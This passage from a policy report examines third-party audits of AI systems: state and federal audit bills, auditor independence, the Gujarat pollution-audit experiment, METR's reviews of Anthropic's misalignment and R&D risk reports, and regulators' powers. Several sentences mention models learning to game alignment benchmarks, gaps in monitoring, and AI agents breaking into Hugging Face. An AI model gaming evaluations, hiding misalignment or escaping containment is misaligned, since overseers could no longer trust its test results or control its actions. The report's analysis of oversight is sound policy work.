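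Its last objection was that voluntary audits could become compulsory in practice, since a company without one might look careless in court. It also pointed out that the bill never explains how a standard becomes "identified". It asked legislators to state that neither the lack of an audit nor a failure to follow a standard can by itself establish negligence or fault. The final law meets this request only in part, because it creates no liability solely for failing to comply with a standard but does not address what a court may conclude from the lack of an audit.

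### Proposals in New York and Congress

New York's RAISE Act does not require audits, but two identical bills would add that requirement. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would require a yearly audit for large developers and a more demanding assessment for very large ones. The table compares them with the Illinois law.

| | Who needs a check | What the checker judges | How often | Who approves the checker |
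|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, SB 315 | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Whether the developer met its framework and transparency duties | Yearly | Nobody |
| New York bills | The same group | Whether it followed its framework, and whether its redactions and public statements are sound | Yearly | The state, from 2029 |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Whether it followed its framework | Yearly | Nobody |
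| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Whether its safeguards are good enough | At least every six months | The US Department of Commerce |

The New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026) would partly fix the problem of vague frameworks by requiring the verifier to identify where a framework needs more clarity and detail for anyone to judge compliance properly. The verifier would also compare the developer's statements about catastrophic risk with its own findings, and would itself publish the summary of its report. Until 2029, a developer could choose any verifier that had no financial link to it. After that, it could choose only a verifier that the state had accredited.

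The Senate bill went to committee in May, and the New York State Assembly's *A. 11636* (2026) followed on 29 July. Both will lapse at the end of 2026, when the legislature's two-year term ends, unless legislators pass them first.

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) goes furthest, because a federally licensed IVO would judge whether a very large developer's safeguards are adequate. Under the bill, safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. In the biological weapons example, the IVO could object to the 70% threshold itself. But there is no agreed way to weigh faster drug research against a small chance of a man-made epidemic, so two competent IVOs could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

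The IVO would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it will respond to any recommended corrections, and the IVO would then have seven days to say whether the response is enough. The bill doesn't set a fine for rejecting a recommendation, but the Commerce Department could make corrections mandatory in some cases. If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model's development or use.

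An IVO could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to act on its advice. But nobody could sue it over a catastrophe, except for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. Some protection may be necessary, because a single disaster could bankrupt an audit firm and few firms would take the work unprotected. Under this rule, though, a merely careless IVO would have little to fear beyond losing its licence.

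The bill also addresses two practical problems that affect other schemes. A very large developer would not need an IVO until a year after the Commerce Department licenses the first one able to take on a client, whereas the Illinois duty starts on a fixed date whether or not there are enough auditors. An IVO whose methods became obsolete would lose its licence, which partly answers the objection that auditing methods are still immature.

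The bill's sponsors argue mainly that it is narrow and predictable. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, said it would give developers clear rules while protecting Americans from catastrophic risk, and his co-sponsor Scott Franklin stressed that it targets only a handful of companies, according to Ripon Advance. The size limits do spare smaller firms the cost, but they don't resolve the harder question for the very large developers, which is whether anyone can yet do the assessment well.

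The sponsors took the FRONTIER Act from a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). As a separate bill, it lets Congress vote on audits without first settling the rest of the larger proposal.

Progress has still been slow. In late August, Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, was pushing for a committee to take up the FRONTIER Act in September. He also wanted to add rules on containing models, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

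*September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month, while AI executives signed an accord on model safety with President Trump as part of a set of voluntary measures. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its current term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

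## Independence, competence and access of outside verifiers

An auditor who hopes a client will renew the contract has a reason to overlook problems. Suppose the credit-model vendor pays a firm €60,000 a year to test its model, and the firm finds that the model wrongly refuses 3% of recent immigrants, above the vendor's limit of 2%. If the firm reports this, the vendor may hire someone else next year. The loan applicants who would benefit from an honest report don't pay the auditor and will probably never read the report.

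EU notified bodies have the same conflict of interest, since the manufacturer usually chooses and pays them, and some have failed badly at assessing medical devices. There is little direct evidence of how much the conflict distorts AI audits, and the best evidence comes from audits of factory pollution in India.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the factory's air and water, and reports to the state regulator. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same factory more than three years running, and a firm that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certification. Yet some auditors can't have been taking all the measurements, because a factory could buy a report for as little as 10,000 rupees (about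 $200), while proper sampling and analysis at a textile plant cost roughly 40,000.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system on 473 factories over two years. They randomly put 233 factories under the new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- **Assignment.** The researchers picked each factory's auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
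- **Payment.** A central pool paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit. Factories under the old system paid about 24,000 on average.
- **Repeat measurements.** Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings.
- **Bonuses.** In the second year, the more accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

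The researchers also had the colleges repeat readings at some factories under the old system. For suspended particles, auditors reported 93% of factories as within the legal limit, but 59% of the repeat readings were above it. Auditors reported 73% of factories as between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the colleges found only 19% in that range. Many auditors had evidently made up numbers that were low enough to pass without attracting attention.

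Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit under the old system and about 5% under the new one. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from recruiting more honest firms. Factories then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants.

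The experiment can't separate the effects of the new system's parts, because every factory in the system was subject to all of them. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. An auditor on higher pay could still take a bribe if nobody repeats the readings, and repeat readings do little if factories can go on choosing auditors known to be lenient. Some false reporting continued under the new system. Auditors placed 39% of factories just below the particle limit, while the repeat readings placed 14% there.

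The fall in pollution probably also depended on factories having reason to fear the regulator, which had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of them in the year before the experiment. If the regulator never acted on reports, more honest ones might not have reduced pollution.

### How the American rules compare

Illinois's audit law and California's SB 813 both let the vendor pay its auditor but forbid fees that depend on the result, such as a bonus for a clean report. The vendor can still drop an auditor after a bad report, so auditors still benefit from a reputation for leniency. Neither law provides for random assignment, a central pool or compulsory repeat tests, although California's agency could make repeat tests a condition of designation when it writes its criteria.

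California's AB 1405 provides for a state registry of AI auditors, due by 2029, which a bank could use to check whether the vendor's auditor is registered. The 2025 version of the bill also gave people a way to report an auditor's misconduct. Both ideas are useful, but Gujarat's auditors were already certified and the state could punish them. Under the old system, nobody routinely repeated their measurements, and a complaints channel only helps if somebody knows that an audit was wrong.

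Repeat tests would work even better for the credit model than they did for factories, because the vendor can freeze a version of its model, while a factory's emissions change from week to week. A second firm could run that version on the same loan files and should get the same error rates. It could also draw a fresh sample of files to check whether the first firm had picked easy ones.

Frontier models are harder to audit, since two honest auditors can disagree about whether a developer's safeguards are adequate. Random assignment also requires enough roughly interchangeable auditors, and a developer could reasonably refuse one that also works for a competitor. A regulator could still choose the auditor from a short list of accredited firms and pay it from a levy on developers, which would remove most of the conflict of interest without random assignment.

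### What a verifier has to see

An independent auditor can still reach a wrong conclusion if the company shows it too little. For the credit model, the main kinds of access support quite different findings:

| Access | What a verifier can find out | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | How often the model wrongly refuses immigrants in the files tested | Whether the developers had tuned the model to those files |
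| Internal documents | Which tests the vendor recorded, including ones the model failed | Tests that nobody wrote down |
| Model internals | Whether the model uses postcodes as a stand-in for ethnic origin | Whether anyone acts on a warning |
| Staff | Whether people follow the written procedures, and who pressed for an early release | Errors that nobody at the company has noticed |

A verifier can learn less from a frontier model's outputs, because the model may have learned what testers want to see. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that companies report results on alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model behaves as intended, but that the models may simply have learned in training to game them. A verifier who suspects this needs to know how the company trained the model and, ideally, to examine its internal workings.

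Verifiers often get a mixture of direct access and evidence supplied by the developer. In September 2026, the non-profit evaluator METR (2026) published a preliminary assessment of how well Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 could do AI research. Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It also let METR use the model for ten business days and see the model's reasoning. METR ran a few tests, but most of its evidence came from Anthropic, so the assessment could hardly be more reliable than the company's own figures.

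### Four levels of assurance

A reader of an audit report needs to know how much the auditor took on trust. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, to make this clear:

- **AAL-1** was the best existing practice in January 2026. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and mainly reaches conclusions about one system. It could support a finding that a particular model did not give useful help with biological weapons in the auditor's tests.
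- **AAL-2** gives the auditor more confidential information, depends less on the company's statements and looks at the company as a whole. It could support a finding that the developer ran the tests it had promised and that managers acted on the results.
- **AAL-3** takes still fewer assumptions for granted and covers the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks. It could support a finding about risks from models that the company uses only internally, even where its own records are incomplete.
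- **AAL-4** is the only level at which the auditor can rule out significant deception by the company.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They think AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, for technical and organisational reasons. The reliability of a clean report today therefore depends partly on the company's honesty. Such a report can reassure a customer who worries about careless mistakes, but it should give little reassurance to one who suspects a cover-up.

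An Illinois audit could be either AAL-1 or AAL-2. The law gives the auditor a right to see documents, so the auditor needn't rely only on the company's summaries. But it doesn't guarantee interviews or tests, and without them the auditor would have to take a good deal of what the company says on trust.

### Grading independence

The AALs mainly describe how much an auditor examines and how little it assumes. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) propose grading independence separately in audits of AI agents. They give each audit three grades from 0 to 3, based on who controls the auditor, whether anyone could have altered the evidence, and how much technology the auditor shares with the system it checks. The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three.

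| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the evidence can withstand |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The team reviews its own work | Nothing: the agent describes what it did |
| 1 | Another team in the same reporting line | Tampering by the agent, but not by the company that keeps the logs |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the company pays | Later tampering, because an outsider holds a fingerprint of the logs |
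| 3 | An organisation that someone else appoints and pays, with enforceable access | Fabrication from the start, because protected hardware produces the records |

An audit under Gujarat's old system would score at most 2, while the experiment raised the score for control of the auditor to 3. An Illinois audit also can't score above 2 as long as the developer pays for it, however good its evidence is.

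Shared technology matters because auditors increasingly use AI themselves. Suppose an auditor checks a hiring agent with a second agent built on the same underlying model. If the model tends to overlook good candidates with foreign degrees, the checker may overlook them too. When each agent misses a share *p* of faults, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the chance that both miss a fault is:

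*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

If two agents each miss 10% of faults and their misses are uncorrelated, both miss 1% of faults. With a correlation of 0.5, both miss 5.5%. Adding more checkers of the same kind helps little, because *n* checkers with correlation ρ are equivalent to only *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, ten checkers are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, and no number of them is equivalent to more than two. Adding one human, or one agent built on different technology, could help more than adding a hundred further copies would.

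Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate that a conventional internal audit would find only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect. The audit they model uses a human team, a second agent from the same model family, and logs that the provider controls. They chose the main inputs themselves, including the assumption that 90% of the second agent's misses have a cause it shares with the first. The result illustrates well how shared weaknesses add up, but it doesn't estimate how real audits perform.

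The grades also don't measure whether the auditor asked the right question. Ghanem and Al-Bander write that a high grade on a badly designed audit provides "only well-attested irrelevance". For instance, tamper-proof records of the hiring agent's work in January don't prove anything about its work in February. Ghanem and Al-Bander consider a conventional audit sufficient for a system that scores applications for a human to decide, so the full protocol would be excessive for the bank's credit model.

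### Who is competent to do the work

ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard published in 2025, covers the organisations that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001. It adds AI-specific requirements to the general rules for certifiers, including on impartiality and auditors' knowledge. A certifier that meets it should be able to judge whether the vendor has a sound procedure for finding bias, which does not require the skill to measure the bias itself. To measure it, the vendor would need a statistician who understands credit data.

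No comparable standard exists for frontier auditors. Brundage and colleagues call for a programme to accredit them, with different certificates for different specialities, and for a body that audits the auditors. They model that body on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created in 2002 to oversee the auditors of listed companies. The board can inspect an audit firm's work, somewhat like the engineering colleges in Gujarat, but it can also punish the firm.

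The supply problem differs between the two markets. Only a handful of companies will need a frontier audit in 2028, but each audit requires people who understand how developers train the largest models, and many of those people work for the developers. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors. That would protect independence but temporarily keep some of the most knowledgeable people out of auditing.

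If the EU required outside checks for credit and hiring, there would be too few verifiers, though pay could help. In Gujarat, more certified auditors volunteered for the new pollution-audit system than it could use, in both years, because it paid properly. Training someone to test a credit model takes longer than persuading a certified pollution auditor to take on more factories, so a legislature would have to announce the requirement well in advance.

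### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's work on Anthropic in 2026 shows how much a verifier's conclusions can depend on access. In an August risk report, Anthropic concluded that its models' misalignment, meaning a tendency to act against their developer's intentions, posed a low risk of catastrophe. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) checked that conclusion for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it. It cut nothing, and its feedback led to small changes that did not alter the review's conclusions.

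Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training. This makes the reassurance short-lived, since the next model will be more capable. They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted its methods would have detected a higher risk.

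The internal report also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. These examples led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An expert who read only the public report would have had too favourable a view of the monitoring and could not have known that it was too favourable.

In an earlier review, in May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's February report, which argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of the evidence was a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion, but only because of evidence that had appeared since, and it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone.

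METR then got much better access. Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team, plus company hardware and workspace, according to 春夏冬's Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026). With extensive private data, METR could question a more specific claim. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

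The private version of the August report was also less reassuring about how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research. The public version said the speed-up was "not yet" a factor of two, as Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. The private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators.

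METR knew far more in November than in October, but outsiders had less chance to check its reasoning because the public saw little of the evidence behind the November findings. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its overall conclusions freely and could tell readers when a finding depended on something Anthropic had removed.

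### Can a verifier be independent without a fee?

METR did the Mythos 5.1 assessment under an unpaid agreement, which removes the financial conflict of interest that corrupted audits in Gujarat. But METR still depends on companies for access. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, acknowledges that needing good relations with the companies affected the process, including which redactions METR contested.

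*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, has close social ties to people at AI companies and holds no power that Anthropic can't take away. METR discloses these ties, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some AI company staff. An accountant with such ties to a client might have to step aside. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't tell its supervisor to leave.

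Gyges is right that METR lacks authority, which makes the bank comparison a poor one, but the conclusion that METR is no meaningful check goes too far. METR has repeatedly published findings unfavorable to Anthropic, including a counting error and a warning threshold that may have been crossed. Its reviews are valuable evidence, but they are a weak safeguard against a company that decides to stop cooperating, and only a legal right of access would fix that.

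### How much secrecy is justified?

Developers have serious reasons to limit access. Anyone who steals a model's parameters can run it without the developer's safeguards, and each additional person with access adds to the risk of a leak. An attacker who learned how a company monitors its models could work out what the monitoring misses. Anthropic said its redactions removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This reason is partly commercial self-interest, but it is also a safety concern if those developers would take less care.

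Most of these reasons justify restricting copying and publication rather than keeping the verifier out. Companies already share secrets with financial auditors, potential buyers and the security testers they hire to test their networks. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to a few members of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system could analyse material too sensitive even for that and pass on only a summary, although the auditor would then have to trust that system.

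For the credit model, these measures resolve most disputes. A verifier can run the model on the vendor's machines and publish error rates for each group without revealing how the model works. Anyone who understands error rates can then judge the result.

Publishing only the conclusion works less well for frontier models than for financial audits. Readers can trust an audit without seeing the accounts because accountants agree on how to check them. Cotra argues that no settled methods exist for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, so other researchers need to see the evidence to develop them. METR's November assessment supports this, since much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure what to make of it. Other experts might have interpreted the evidence differently, but they could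 not see it.

Some of that evidence probably should stay secret. The weakness is that Anthropic, which had an interest in how the findings looked, decided which parts. A second verifier with the same access could review each redaction and publish how many it considered necessary, without revealing their contents.

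## What regulators receive and what they can do with it

Companies keep most of their assessments to themselves unless a regulator asks. In the EU, the credit-model vendor will hold its full risk assessment on file. A California landlord covered by the state's privacy regulations will report how many assessments it made, but not what it found. The main duties differ in who receives the information, how much they get and when:

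| Method | Law | Recipient | Content | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On request | EU, technical documentation | Market surveillance authority | The whole file, including the risk assessment | Whenever the authority asks, for ten years after release |
| On request | Colorado | Attorney general | Records that show compliance | During an investigation; companies keep them for at least three years |
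| Registration | EU database | The public, in most cases | Purpose, outline of the data and logic, instructions for use, declaration of conformity | Before release |
| Notification | EU, fundamental rights impact assessment | Market surveillance authority | The completed questionnaire | Once the deployer has finished the assessment |
| Periodic filing | California privacy regulations | California Privacy Protection Agency | Number of assessments, types of data, a signed statement | By 1 April 2028, then yearly |
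| Periodic filing | California and Illinois frontier laws | State emergency agency | Summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
| Reporting | South Korea, very large models | Ministry of Science and ICT | Results of the company's risk management | After the company has taken the required measures |
| Submission before release | China, public generative AI | Cyberspace Administration of China | Security assessment and details of the algorithm | In practice, before public launch |

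### Keeping the file until someone asks

A provider in the EU must hand over its technical documentation when an authority makes a reasoned request. This spares the authority thousands of files it would never read, and when it asks for one, it gets the whole file instead of a summary. But the authority has to know which file to ask for. It can't rely on complaints to find out, because few rejected applicants will know that the model was at fault.

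Colorado relies on the same method. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* requires deployers to keep records for at least three years after each decision. The records may include the tool's version number and a log of changes, so an investigator could work out which version of the credit model refused a particular applicant.

Colorado's 2024 law, as amended by the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25B-004*, would have let the attorney general require a developer to hand over its documentation within 90 days. The law that replaced it dropped some duties to report to the attorney general, according to Hunton's *Colorado AI Act Amended and Effective Date Delayed*, and its enforcement section doesn't include the power to demand documentation. The attorney general can still investigate under general consumer protection law, but needs cause to believe that someone has broken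 it. That makes it harder to request documentation from twenty credit vendors just to compare them, though such a comparison might reveal that one had never tested its model on immigrants.

A refused applicant in Colorado may learn more about the model than the attorney general routinely does. An applicant who asks can get the tool's name and version, its developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used. A bank can include the required notice in the refusal letter it must already send under federal law.

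### The EU database and the bank's notification

Before releasing the credit model, the vendor must register it in an EU database that anyone can search. Police and migration systems go in a restricted section, and critical infrastructure systems go in national registers.

The public entry includes the instructions for use, which gives the vendor another reason to leave out error rates for specific groups. If the vendor includes its 2% rate of wrong refusals for recent immigrants, competitors and journalists can read it.

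The European Commission proposed ending registration for systems that providers exempt from the high-risk rules. Legislators kept the requirement, and the preamble to the European Union's 2026 amendment calls it "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". However, they deleted two items from the registration entry: a short summary of why the system is exempt and the list of countries where it is available.

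The payslip reader's vendor would therefore still declare that the tool performs a narrow procedural task, but would no longer explain why. This would save the vendor very little work, since it must still write down its full reasoning and give it to any authority that asks. The public would lose more than the vendor gains, because a consumer group could see that the vendor had claimed an exemption but would have no explanation to challenge.

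Public bodies that use high-risk AI must also register, and their entries include a summary of their fundamental rights impact assessment. A private bank doesn't have to register, but it sends its completed questionnaire to the market surveillance authority, normally its financial supervisor. It can start using the model without waiting for a reply.

### Periodic filing in California and Illinois

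By 1 April 2028, a landlord covered by California's privacy regulations must report on the risk assessments it made in 2026 and 2027. The report must give the number of assessments and the categories of personal information involved, and an executive must sign a statement that the landlord carried out the assessments. The privacy agency or the state attorney general can require the landlord to submit the full assessments within 30 days.

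The agency can use the filing as an index of which businesses have assessments and pick some to read. An EU authority can do this only from the public database. The agency learns nothing about quality from the filing, though, because a careless one-page assessment counts the same as a thorough one.

California and Illinois require large frontier developers to send a state emergency agency summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries are due every three months by default, but a developer can propose another reasonable schedule. Outsiders might not otherwise know about these risks, since a developer can use a model for months before releasing it.

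The Illinois General Assembly requires a summary of "any assessment" the developer has made. The framework that must cover internal use does not become mandatory until 2028, so a developer that made no assessment in 2027 would seem to have no summary to send.

From 1 January 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois without a current disclosure statement. The statement covers only the company's names, addresses, major owners and contacts, so the requirement is closer to registration than to licensing. The agency can charge a company $1,000 a day for not filing, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the annual revenue of any company covered.

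### Submission in China and reporting in South Korea

China's rules on algorithms give companies ten working days after launch to file, but in practice a generative AI service that can sway public opinion needs clearance before it opens to the public. Officials also test the models. Employees of Chinese AI companies told the *Financial Times* in 2024 that officials had come to their offices to do this, and one said that his company failed at first, was given no clear reason, and needed months to pass.

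Early submission lets a regulator stop a dangerous system before it harms anyone, which none of the other methods can do. How much it protects people depends on what the regulator checks. China's rules require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values", and much of the testing concerns political content, so a model could pass and still give bad medical advice.

South Korea requires much less. Companies with high-impact AI must keep documents showing their safety measures, while developers of very large models must report the results of their risk management to the Ministry of Science and ICT. If a company fails to report, the ministry must first order it to comply, and can fine it only if it ignores the order.

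### What the vendor and the bank would send

In the EU, the vendor's public entry might state that its model scores consumers from 0 to 1,000 for personal loans, using income, debts, payment history and rent payments. The vendor would attach the declaration of conformity and the instructions for use, and keep its test results on file.

The bank would report to its supervisor who is at risk and what it will do about it. If the template requires numbers, the report would include the 8,000 recent immigrants who apply each year and the 160 whom the improved model would wrongly refuse, before loan officers catch any errors. The supervisor could then ask how the figure of 160 was calculated, but would have to get the answer from the vendor.

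Elsewhere the regulator would receive even less. In Colorado, the vendor gives documentation to the bank, and neither routinely sends anything to the attorney general. In South Korea, neither would normally file anything unless it asked the ministry to confirm whether the model is high-impact. China's filing duty doesn't cover the credit model. None of these regulators would automatically receive the vendor's tests on immigrants, which are the best evidence of whether the model is fair.

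### Who may read the documents

Article 78 of the AI Act requires authorities to protect trade secrets and source code. They may request only the data they strictly need, and must delete it when they no longer need it. When police, immigration or asylum authorities develop their own high-risk systems, the technical documentation stays on their premises, and only inspectors with the right security clearance may see it.

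Illinois limits access to the summaries on internal use to officials with a specific need to know. Its public-records law exempts those summaries, incident reports, auditors' working papers, unredacted audit reports and employees' reports. California has similar exemptions for incident reports, internal-use summaries and employees' reports.

The Illinois exemption for employees seems to contain a drafting mistake. It covers reports made under Section 30 of the Act, but the rules on employees' reports are in Section 20. A court would probably correct this, but an employee deciding whether to report a danger may not want to rely on a court doing so.

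The Act's treatment of audit reports is a bigger problem. The developer removes whatever it thinks it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, then publishes the redacted report and sends the same version to the emergency agency and the attorney general. The Act allows the redactions even if they ask for access. The developer has to describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as secrecy permits, and keep the full report for as long as the model is deployed plus five years.

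If a developer released a model that scored 75% on a biological weapons test, above the developer's own limit of 70%, it might redact the score on national security grounds. The attorney general would know that the developer broke its promise but not by how much, even though the size of the penalty depends on the severity of the violation. A lawsuit might force the developer to hand over the full report, but the attorney general would have to decide whether to sue before seeing it.

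### Does secrecy make companies more honest?

The case for confidentiality is that people write more frankly when competitors and opposing lawyers can't read the result. In a public assessment, a vendor might write that "performance may vary for applicants with limited credit history", while in a private one it could write that the model wrongly refuses 4% of recent immigrants and that nobody yet knows how to fix it. The more specific disclosure is far more useful to anyone trying to reduce the harm.

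Anthropic's August 2026 risk report fits this argument, because the private version was less reassuring than the public one. But the case also shows the danger of hidden assessments, since the public learned of the difference only because METR had read the private version.

Companies still have a strong reason to be guarded in a confidential assessment, because the regulator that reads it can punish them for what it finds. The vendor in Burnat and Davidson's model limits auditing for this reason, and keeping the evidence from the public wouldn't change that. A confidential summary written by the developer also lacks the evidence from outside the company's control that an independent audit or a report from someone else would give the regulator.

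Colorado's law shows how penalties can discourage frank records. A company that breaks the law knowingly or repeatedly can lose its 60 days to fix the violation. A bank that writes down that its notices are defective makes it easier to prove that it knew. Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, wants the state's rules to limit "knowing" and "repeated" to systemic or uncorrected failures. That would help the Chamber's members, but it would also protect a bank that finds a problem, records it and fixes it promptly.

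There is little direct evidence on how publication changes what AI companies write. If confidentiality does make them more candid, that is a reason to withhold sensitive details from the public, not from the regulator. Illinois has exempted unredacted audit reports from its public-records law, so officials could receive them without making them public. For the credit model, the public could still see the most important result, the error rate for each group.

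### Powers to investigate, withdraw and fine

A regulator that suspects a problem can do much more in the EU than in most other places:

| Authority | How it can investigate | How it can stop a system | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU market surveillance authority | Demand documents and data, inspect premises, test the system | Order its withdrawal or recall | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for most high-risk duties |
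| Colorado attorney general | Demand records and testimony after finding cause | Ask a court for an order | $20,000 per violation |
| California Privacy Protection Agency | Demand assessments, carry out audits | Order the business to stop a violation | About $2,700 per violation, or $8,000 if intentional |
| Illinois attorney general | Read redacted audit reports, sue | No power in the frontier law | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
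| South Korean ministry | Demand documents and inspect when it suspects a violation | Order the company to suspend or correct it | 30 million won, about $20,000 |

An EU authority can examine the vendor's training and test data, remotely if appropriate. It can demand the source code only if it needs the code to assess compliance and the documents and other tests have proved insufficient. Under general product law, it can inspect premises without warning and acquire a product under a false identity, for instance by posing as a small lender seeking to buy the credit model.

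Suppose the bank's supervisor runs the model on old loan files and finds that it wrongly refuses 5% of recent immigrants, although the technical file gives 2%. The supervisor can order the vendor to correct the model within a set period of at most 15 working days. If the vendor doesn't, the supervisor can restrict the model or take it off the market. It can also order action on a system that meets every requirement but still endangers people's rights.

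If a supervisor made the bank withdraw the model, the bank would need another way to decide all of its roughly 1,900 applications a week, perhaps an older scorecard that treats immigrants even worse. The supervisor might do more good by letting the bank keep using it on condition that loan officers review every applicant with a short credit history until the vendor has fixed the model.

The 2026 amendment also reduced the maximum fine for small mid-caps, which now face the lower of the fixed amount and the percentage of turnover, as smaller firms already did. If the vendor has 600 employees and a turnover of €120 million, its maximum fine falls from €15 million to €3.6 million. Testing that costs €300,000 then pays for itself only if skipping it carries more than an 8% chance of the maximum fine, up from 2%.

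A bank that skips the fundamental rights impact assessment may face an even smaller penalty. The Act's €15 million fine covers breaches of a deployer's general duties under Article 26, but not failure to carry out the assessment under Article 27. Member states must set penalties for any other infringement, so the bank's penalty will depend on the country.

Colorado can fine a company up to $20,000 per violation, and it counts a separate violation for each consumer or transaction. If the bank failed to notify 500 refused applicants, the theoretical maximum would be $10 million, but the bank would usually get 60 days to send the missing notices first. From January 2028, the attorney general must report each year how many cases the office brought, how many of these 60-day periods it offered and how many companies missed the deadline, so legislators can see whether the arrangement works.

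### The AI Office's new powers

The AI Office alone supervises many AI systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models, as well as AI in very large online platforms and search engines. If the developer of a general-purpose model sells its own AI hiring agent, the AI Office supervises the developer, while a national authority supervises the employers that use the agent. Exceptions to the AI Office's sole supervision include critical infrastructure and systems that banks provide for their own financial services.

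Under Articles 75a to 75c, the AI Office can begin with a simple request for information, which the developer may ignore, although a misleading answer can lead to a fine. If the AI Office makes the request by formal decision, the developer has to answer. The AI Office can also order the developer to preserve data, give access to the agent and explain how it works, and it can bring in outside experts and auditors.

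During an inspection, officials can enter the developer's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. Where national law requires a court's permission, the judge checks that the inspection is not arbitrary or excessive, but cannot review whether it is necessary.

The AI Office must send a developer its preliminary findings before deciding that the developer has broken the law. The developer can then offer commitments, for example to test the hiring agent on candidates with foreign degrees. If the AI Office accepts the commitments, it makes them legally binding and closes the case. This could fix the agent sooner than years of litigation, but other developers would not learn whether the original conduct was illegal. The AI Office can reopen the case if the developer breaks a commitment or provided incomplete information.

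The AI Office can fine companies for breaching any applicable part of the Act, including duties that are not on the list of breaches subject to the standard fines. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on a company that resists an investigation or ignores an order. For a developer with €3.65 billion in yearly turnover, that is up to €500,000 a day. The AI Office must publish its decisions on fines and commitments and name the companies.

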